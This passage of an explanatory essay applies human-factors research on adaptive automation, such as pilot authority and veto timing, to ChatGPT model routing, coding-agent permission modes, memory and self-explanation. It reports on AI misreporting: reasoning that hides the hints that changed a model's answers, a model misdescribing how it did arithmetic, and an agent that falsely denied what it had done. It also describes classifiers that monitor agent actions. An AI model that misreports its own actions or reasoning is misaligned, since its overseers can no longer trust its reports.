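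The students with the key also reported more workload than those with the EEG system, whose ratings were 20 per cent lower (p = .006). Performance did not differ significantly. The students took part in separate experiments, so they were not randomly assigned to the two systems. But the two groups that followed a partner's schedule gave similar workload ratings, 63.3 and 60.5, which suggests that the students in the two experiments were comparable.

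This result is weak evidence for using brain waves as a trigger. Students who followed somebody else's EEG did not differ significantly in performance or workload from those who followed their own. With about 18 students per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, the EEG system's clearest advantage was sparing students from having to decide when to make the change, which a simple timer would also do.

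The key also made asking for help unusually laborious, because a minute of automation took six presses. Most students used the automation for only about 7 per cent of the time, or roughly 19 presses in 45 minutes. That many presses take very little time, so most of the burden probably came from repeatedly checking their own performance and considering whether to press. Students who pressed more often did worse at the circle task. Bailey and colleagues thought that operating the automation distracted them, but students who were struggling also had more reason to press. A switch that stayed on until the operator turned it off might have been less demanding.

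Other comparisons are less favourable to adaptive systems. In an experiment that Ruff and Calhoun describe, the same people supervised simulated aircraft under two arrangements. The amount of help they got with analysing images depended on their performance in one, while in the other they could change it whenever they liked. When they controlled it, they were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the screen but slightly slower to analyse the images. Setting the automation may have kept them alert but taken some of their time.

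In another experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and were then tested for four hours, partly in loud noise. In one group, particular events triggered the automation. In another, the operator's performance triggered it, and in the third, operators controlled it themselves. None of the three arrangements produced clearly better performance. People who controlled the automation managed the process more actively and felt more confident. Those whose performance triggered it reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety than either of the other groups.

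This contradicts any general rule that adaptable automation is more tiring. The students in Bailey's experiments had practised for only 20 minutes, and deciding when to use automation may become easier with training. The triggers also differed. Automation that steps in whenever someone does badly may feel like criticism, while people can't easily tell when their brain waves have triggered a change.

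A better control can also make it easier for an operator to ask for a change. Ruff and Calhoun describe one that lets the operator draw an aircraft's future path on a map using the aircraft's stick and throttle. Operators typically drew a complex path in less than a minute, which saved about 90 per cent of their attention compared with the estimated time to fly the path by hand.

### When there is no time to ask

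Some decisions must be made too quickly for any control to help. Inagaki's main example is an engine failure during take-off. Pilots have to stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1 and continue if it has reached V1, because above V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop. They have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and begin to slow down. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

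Inagaki compared the expected losses from leaving this decision to the pilot and to the computer. A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the answer depends on the aircraft's speed. Suppose that 10 per cent of alerts below V1 are false, and that stopping unnecessarily costs 1 unit. A computer that always stops then loses 0.1 units per alert on average. A pilot who recognises half of the false alerts loses only 0.05 units in this way, but sometimes reacts too late. If the pilot is late on a proportion h of alerts and each late reaction costs L, the pilot's average loss is

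0.05 + h × L

The pilot does better than the computer when h × L is less than 0.05. At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so a short delay does almost no harm and the pilot should decide. Just below V1, a delay could send the aircraft off the end of the runway. If L is 20, the pilot does better only if they are late on fewer than one alert in 400.

Inagaki's full model led to a similar conclusion. The pilot should have authority at speeds well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between these speeds, the answer depends on the circumstances. This contradicts the common aviation principle that people should always have final authority over automation.

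Defenders of that principle could propose a better display. Pilots who see "engine failure" must work out whether to stop or go, so the display could show "Go" or "Abort" instead. Inagaki recommended such a display if pilots were to keep authority throughout. But in a 1999 experiment, Inagaki, Takae and Moray found that a better display alone did not make decisions as accurate as transferring authority between the person and the computer did.

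The computer can also be wrong. The Turkish Airlines autothrottle described earlier had the authority to reduce power on landing, and did so because of a false altimeter reading. Inagaki acknowledged that if operators have to watch constantly for such errors, giving the computer authority adds to their work.

The US Air Force has given a computer this kind of authority on its F-16 fighters since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It starts the recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. Inagaki describes such a system as warning the pilot to pull up, then taking control only if the pilot does not respond. Pilots can override Auto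 GCAS, according to Defence Blog.

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had been the largest cause of death among F-16 pilots, accounting for 75 per cent according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that one of the pilots was a trainee who had lost consciousness under high g-forces. An unconscious pilot cannot request or approve automation, so a system that required either would have let the aircraft crash.

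These rescues are strong evidence that automatic authority can save lives, but they don't show how much it has lowered the accident rate. That would require comparing crashes per flying hour with and without the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. A count of rescues can't confirm that figure because it omits the crashes that the system failed to prevent. It also omits the times when the system pulled up unnecessarily.

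The system's decision is also easier than the one a pilot faces during takeoff. Pulling up is almost always the right response to approaching ground, whereas either stopping or continuing after an engine alert could be disastrous. Because the system waits until the last moment, it rarely takes over from a pilot who was about to act. Pilots don't need to supervise it from minute to minute, so it can have authority without adding much to their work.

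A few more seconds can be enough to leave the decision to a person. The system that prevents collisions between airliners tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they are supposed to begin within five seconds. Inagaki notes that its advice is occasionally unnecessary, and that pilots may disregard it if they are certain it is wrong.

### Consent, veto and orders given in advance

Several designs fall between a system that waits for orders and one that acts alone, and they divide the decision between the operator and the system. These designs differ in what happens if the operator does nothing and in what the operator has to watch.

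| Design | If the operator does nothing | What the operator has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| The operator orders each change | Nothing changes | Their own workload and performance |
| The system asks for consent | Nothing changes | Each request, and whether it makes sense |
| The system announces a change and allows time for a veto | The change goes ahead | Each announcement, before time runs out |
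| The system acts, then allows an override | The change has already happened | The result, and whether it is still reversible |
| The system acts under conditions that the operator set earlier | The change happens when the conditions are met | Whether those conditions still suit the situation |

Requiring the operator's consent is safer when an unwanted action would be worse than a missed one, as with firing a weapon. When failing to act would be worse, as with an aircraft heading for the ground, it is safer to let the automation act unless the operator vetoes it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended that designers of military systems start with consent or veto, and thought both left authority with the operator. They made an exception for urgent responses that protect the crew, which the automation could start without permission. Inagaki disagrees about vetoes, and holds that a system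 that goes ahead unless someone stops it already violates the principle of human authority.

Who is right depends largely on whether the operator has a realistic chance to use the veto. Suppose that an operator looks at the announcements at random moments, m seconds apart on average, and needs five seconds to judge one. If the system waits T seconds before acting, the chance that the operator looks early enough to stop it is

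1 − e^(−(T − 5)/m)

| Time allowed for a veto | Operator looks every 20 seconds on average | Operator looks every 40 seconds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 22% | 12% |
| 30 seconds | 71% | 46% |
| 60 seconds | 94% | 75% |

A busy operator checks the display less often. A system that takes over tasks because the operator is overloaded therefore announces its changes when the operator is least able to veto them. A sound or flashing light would make the operator more likely to notice a change in time, but it would also interrupt someone who is already overloaded.

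Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated a burst steam generator tube in a nuclear plant, where either an operator or the automation could shut off the flow in a pipe. Inagaki reports that the task took the least time on average when the automation went ahead unless the operator vetoed it. Workload was lowest when the automation acted first and informed the operator afterwards. The operators were also simulated, so the results show that saving time and reducing workload can conflict, but not how real operators would behave.

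Letting the operator override the automation after it has acted works only if the action can be reversed. For example, an operator can cancel a new route soon after the aircraft turns, but can't undo a missile strike. Miller warns that the operator may intervene too late, or may make the system unstable by intervening halfway.

People also differ in which arrangement they prefer. In Ruff and Calhoun's comparison of adaptive and adaptable automation, strongly extraverted people tended to choose a setting that acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people chose one that needed their consent. Letting operators choose may make them more comfortable, but those who prefer a veto may still not notice the automation's announcements in time to use it.

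The system can also prompt operators to decide, so that they do not have to remember to ask for help. In an experiment with 60 people on a simulated industrial process, one group could change the level of automation freely, another received prompts to consider a change, and a third had to make a choice. All three approaches reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose more automation when it was noisy. This suggests that people can sometimes recognise when they need help. The group that had to choose did slightly better than the others.

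Operators can set rules for the automation in advance, when they are less busy. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommended letting soldiers specify before a mission when automation should take over, as the crew of an Army helicopter could with a system called the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. For example, a pilot might tell the automation to handle the radio whenever the aircraft comes under fire. The pilot knows the rule but not exactly when it will apply, and may forget it or find that it no longer suits the mission.

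Recent designs combine several of these arrangements. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the automation on uncrewed naval boats carry out routine manoeuvres on its own and report them afterwards. Actions that are dangerous or could escalate a conflict would need human approval. Before a mission, the crew could lock some actions so that nobody could switch them to automatic later. The proposal is still a concept, and only four naval experts, working in two pairs, evaluated the designs behind it. The experts preferred different amounts of automation for different steps, but van Tuijn and colleagues warn that operators might become confused about who is in control.

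The proposal's setting for dangerous actions could add to that confusion. It is called "human-approved execution", but it also lets the system act when a visible countdown runs out. A dangerous action could then count as approved even though the operator was busy elsewhere and never saw the request.

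## AI assistants and agents that change what they do

AI products now often change how they work while people are using them. ChatGPT may switch models between messages, or adjust an answer to details it stored months earlier. An agent, an AI system that can take actions such as running programs or sending email, may switch between asking permission and acting alone. The user is the operator in these cases, because they supervise the work and have to deal with what goes wrong.

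### Automatic choice of model

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it turned ChatGPT into a single system that switched between models automatically. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, a fast model answered most questions and a slower reasoning model answered harder ones. Software called a router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead.

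OpenAI kept training the router on what people did, including when they switched models by hand. The router's rule for choosing a model could therefore change as users adapted to it, as in the example of the dispatcher's messages. Someone who worked out in August which questions went to the reasoning model could not count on that still being true in October.

The router that switched GPT-5 between models broke down for part of the first day. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Until then, users who got poor answers could not tell whether the model was weak or the router was broken. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

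Within a week, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and restored an older model, GPT-4o, for paying customers. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users could see which model had answered by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. This helped users who already suspected a switch but did not alert anyone else.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. Like a workload trigger, this trigger depends on an estimate of the user's state, but it can also override the user's choice. In a statement that Willison also reproduced, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switched one message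 at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

Many users were angry. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that they could not turn the switching off and that it was not very clear when a switch happened. The Decoder noted that Turley's description covered emotional topics in general, not only acute distress. On OpenAI's forum, one user complained in *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* that answers were labelled "GPT-5 used" after they had chosen GPT-4o. Another said that their messages had not been sensitive at all and that the mobile app made the switch hard to see.

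These complaints don't show how many switches went unnoticed, because people who missed a switch couldn't complain about it. Unnecessary switches are likely even with a good detector, because acute distress, like overload, is rare. If one message in 1,000 comes from someone in distress and the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, about ten of every eleven messages it flags will be false alarms, so most people who notice a switch will be right to think they didn't need it. OpenAI might reasonably accept this, since overlooking somebody in danger is worse than giving an unexpectedly careful answer.

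A person in distress may be badly placed to judge which model would help, and this is a reason not to ask for consent before switching. The software should still disclose the switch afterwards. A message saying that it had detected distress could itself be upsetting, but a neutral label naming the model would avoid this.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to an updated fast model, GPT-5 Instant, instead of the reasoning model when users had selected "Auto" or a model that did not reason at length. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5 Instant now handled these messages just as well as the reasoning model did. Users who had learned in September to recognise a switch between models by a slower answer would no longer have that clue.

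OpenAI later withdrew most of the switching based on difficulty. In December 2025, it ended this switching on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, where people then got the fast model unless they asked for more thinking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* said the change was meant to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggested that the company was saving money and betting that people wouldn't notice, while The Decoder observed that most users don't want to wait for a reasoning model. On 14 September 2026, OpenAI also ended switching based on difficulty on its Plus and Pro plans, but kept automatic switching for safety.

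By the end of October 2026, paying users used a slider to choose how much ChatGPT should think, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Automatic extra thinking remained a setting for businesses. ChatGPT could still change models when someone reached a usage limit. For example, subscribers to the $200 plan who used up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continued on an older model at a medium level of thinking.

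For most paying ChatGPT users, the amount of thinking the model does went from adaptive to adaptable. They no longer have to guess what the router will do, but they have to judge how hard a question is before they see the answer. This kind of decision made work more tiring for the students in Bailey's experiments, although those students also had three other tasks to attend to.

A manual setting is also predictable only if its effect stays the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced one of its models' thinking time at two settings and, by mistake, at a third called "Extended". The company corrected the mistake and explained it on 4 February. For 25 days, people who selected "Extended" got less thinking time than before, although they had not asked for a change and the label did not show one.

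### Permission settings in coding agents

A coding agent edits a programmer's files and runs commands. A wrong command can destroy work or publish private data, so the agent's settings determine which commands need the user's approval. The main approval settings in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, cover much the same range as Miller's grades of authority.

| Setting | Who decides about an action | If the user does nothing |
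|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | The user, each time | The agent waits |
| Allow rules | The user, in advance, for a type of command | Matching commands run |
| Auto mode | A classifier, which is separate software that checks for danger | The action runs unless the classifier blocks it |
| Bypassing permissions | The agent | The action runs |

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier tries to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent usually looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

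This handoff can come when the user has not followed the work for an hour. Because the agent has repeatedly tried things that looked dangerous, the user starts getting requests to approve commands. They need to understand what the agent was attempting, and why, before they can judge the next one.

The settings can also produce mode errors. Suppose a user has written a rule that lets the agent run any Python program. Auto mode ignores the rule because such a program can do almost anything. The rule applies again as soon as the user switches to another mode, which takes one keyboard shortcut. The same rule can therefore be harmless in one mode and risky in another, even though the user has not edited it.

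Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people have largely stopped reading permission requests. Users approved 97 per cent of requests to run a command but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. Most commands are harmless, so users could approve 97 per cent of them without being careless. The comparison with plans isn't conclusive either, since plans may be wrong more often. Many users had given up on individual approval altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

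Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by having 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a practice environment and replacing the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, much as Bainbridge would have expected of people watching for a rare event.

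The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, which is less than one percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers working on their own projects might be more careful, but they could be several times as careful and still do worse than the classifier. The experiment also measured only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent. Anthropic reported that one customer saw at least one block in about 10 per cent of sessions, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken.

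A comparison of real sessions also favoured auto mode, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Neither comparison measured how well users understood the state of their project or how well they coped when the agent handed decisions back. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

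Similar settings have spread beyond programming. Since June 2026, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether it asks every time before using a connected app, only before making changes, or only before important changes. In September, OpenAI applied each user's general setting to new connections to their health data. By default, that setting allows ChatGPT to take low-risk actions without asking. OpenAI justified the change by saying that over 70 per cent of people who used the feature had already chosen not to approve each use. Users with such a setting have to predict which actions the software will treat as low-risk.

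### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

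Anthropic concluded that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when necessary. This is plausible, but users who no longer approve each action have to interrupt the agent to stop it, where before they could refuse an action. Interruptions could become more common for this reason even if users paid no more attention. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to delegate from the start.

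An interruption shows that somebody was watching at that moment, but it doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous action. In about 32 per cent of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Bainbridge put the limit for watching an uneventful display at half an hour, so users can't reasonably supervise the longest turns by watching them in full.

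The agent can also return decisions to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about 35 per cent of the cases where it stopped, it offered a choice between approaches. This saves the user from constantly monitoring for such decisions, but the software asks only when it detects that it is uncertain, so it can still make mistakes without asking.

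Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed a scale for these arrangements in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). It names each level after the user's role, whereas Sheridan and Verplank's scale described what the computer does. Its "operator" directs the work closely, a narrower meaning than the term usually has in human factors.

| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work, and the agent helps on request |
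| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or an action needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it |

A single session can pass through several of these levels. A programmer might plan a change with the agent, leave it to write the code in auto mode, and then approve commands one at a time after several actions are blocked. Each level describes what the user is supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. A user who approves every request without reading it counts as an approver but has less influence than an attentive observer.

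Mica Endsley, whose experiments on levels of automation appeared earlier, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Endsley contended that the more intelligent and adaptive a system is, the less able people are to understand it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from an agent's abilities, so designers could give a very capable agent little autonomy. But if Endsley is right, keeping users closely involved would not ensure that they understood what they were approving. Endsley's ironies are arguments about what tends to happen, not measurements, and a more capable agent could also make fewer mistakes that users need to understand.

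### From writing code to reviewing it

Some companies now have agents write code and engineers review it. Anthropic reports that a team at Adobe uses Claude Code in auto mode to build and check web pages, and that its engineers then review the finished changes. At Nuro, agents work overnight and deliver their changes by morning. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that between August and December 2025, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session on average to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, because they watched it less closely, or both.

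An AI agent that works all night could produce more code than one person can check carefully in a day. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an engineer arrives in the morning to find 4,500 new lines. Reading them at six seconds a line would take seven and a half hours, leaving almost no time to plan the work or fix mistakes. The engineer would have to review selectively or have software do some of the checking.

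Software engineers have an advantage over Bainbridge's plant operators because they can often test a program without understanding every line. But tests check only what someone thought to test, and an engineer who did not write the code may not know what else could go wrong. Judging the code also takes skills that people may lose, or never acquire, if they stop writing code themselves.

### Memory and personalisation

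An assistant that remembers its user can start answering differently even if its model and permissions stay the same. ChatGPT stores details about its users and draws on their past conversations. In October 2025, it began automatically prioritising saved details based on factors such as how recent they were and how often the user mentioned the subject. In June 2026, OpenAI began introducing a version that also updates these details automatically.

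Suppose someone tells an AI assistant they are short of money, then gets a better job, and months later asks for a hotel in Rome. The assistant may suggest only cheap hotels. The user can't tell from the list that the assistant narrowed it because of an old conversation, and won't notice that other hotels are missing. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone, accuracy or memory can cause a backlash. People are probably more likely to notice a new tone, which appears in every answer, than a missing hotel.

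Since May 2026, OpenAI has let users open a list under an answer showing the memories, past chats and instructions that helped personalise it. They can correct or delete outdated items. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor, and users see it only if they think to open it.

A user can also ask the same question in a temporary chat, which by default does not use memory. One comparison proves little, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant suggested only cheap hotels in all five ordinary chats but in just one of five temporary chats, memory would be a likely explanation, though few people will hold ten conversations to find out.

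Some stored information serves safety rather than personalisation. OpenAI has described "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that ChatGPT can use for a limited time if there is a serious safety concern. They help it recognise a warning sign that would look harmless on its own. An answer may therefore be unusually cautious because of a conversation the user is no longer thinking about.

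ChatGPT also estimates whether a user is under 18 and, if so, applies extra safeguards. The estimate uses signals such as the age of the account and the times of day when the user is active. An adult can check whether the safeguards are on and remove them by proving their age with a selfie, but can't see how the software weighed the signals to reach its estimate.

### Whether a model can explain itself

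Turley said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, which leaves users relying on the model's own answer. A cockpit display, by contrast, gets the current mode from the system that controls it. A language model produces statements about itself in the same way as its other text, and can reliably name the active model only if its training or the software around it provides that information. A label that the routing software attaches to each answer would be more dependable, and users wouldn't have to ask for it.

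Explanations of why a model did something are harder to trust. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether it appeared in the model's written reasoning. It appeared about 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. In the other cases, a reader would not have learned from the reasoning what had changed the answer.

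Lindsey and colleagues found a similar gap in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer but gave an inaccurate explanation when the researchers asked how it had done so. It described the method that children learn at school, in which they add the last digits and carry the one.

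Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced, and newer ones may describe themselves more accurately. But OpenAI has reported misconduct by its agents in 2026, including a case where an agent falsely denied what it had done.

Users can check some explanations. If an agent reports that it changed a file because a test was failing, the programmer can restore the old file and run the test. But a user who can't run such a check may accept a wrong action because the explanation sounds sensible, so an inaccurate explanation could be worse than none. Even accurate explanations did little to help people reject bad advice in experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues.

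Endsley argued that the more naturally an AI communicates, the harder it is for people to judge how far to trust it. A fluent paragraph can sound just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Designers can reduce this problem by having ordinary software keep a running record of facts such as which model answered, which memories it received and which commands it ran. Users can then compare any reasons the model gives with that record.

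### Differences from cockpits and control rooms

Findings about pilots who have seconds to react do not apply to most uses of a chatbot, because the user can usually reread an answer, ask again or try another assistant. Agents' mistakes are also often reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface were irreversible, although Claude itself made the estimate and rare mistakes can still be serious.

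In other respects, users of AI products are worse off than pilots. Airlines train pilots on a particular aircraft, while most people get no training before they use a chatbot. Users also can't build up years of experience with a system that changes every few weeks, because what they learn may soon be out of date. OpenAI, for example, made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in ChatGPT on 5 May 2026, then changed how it responded on 28 May and again on 24 June.

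However, regular users get a lot of practice. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. Most experiments on adaptive automation tested students who had practised for minutes or hours, so their results may underestimate how well regular users learn to read an agent's behaviour and how much they come to rely on it.

The adaptive systems in the cockpit experiments gave people more help when they seemed overloaded. A usage limit instead moves the heaviest users to a less capable model, possibly during their hardest work. The supplier sets such limits partly to control its own costs, so users cannot assume that a change is meant to help them. Those who don't notice the change may keep trusting the answers as much as before.
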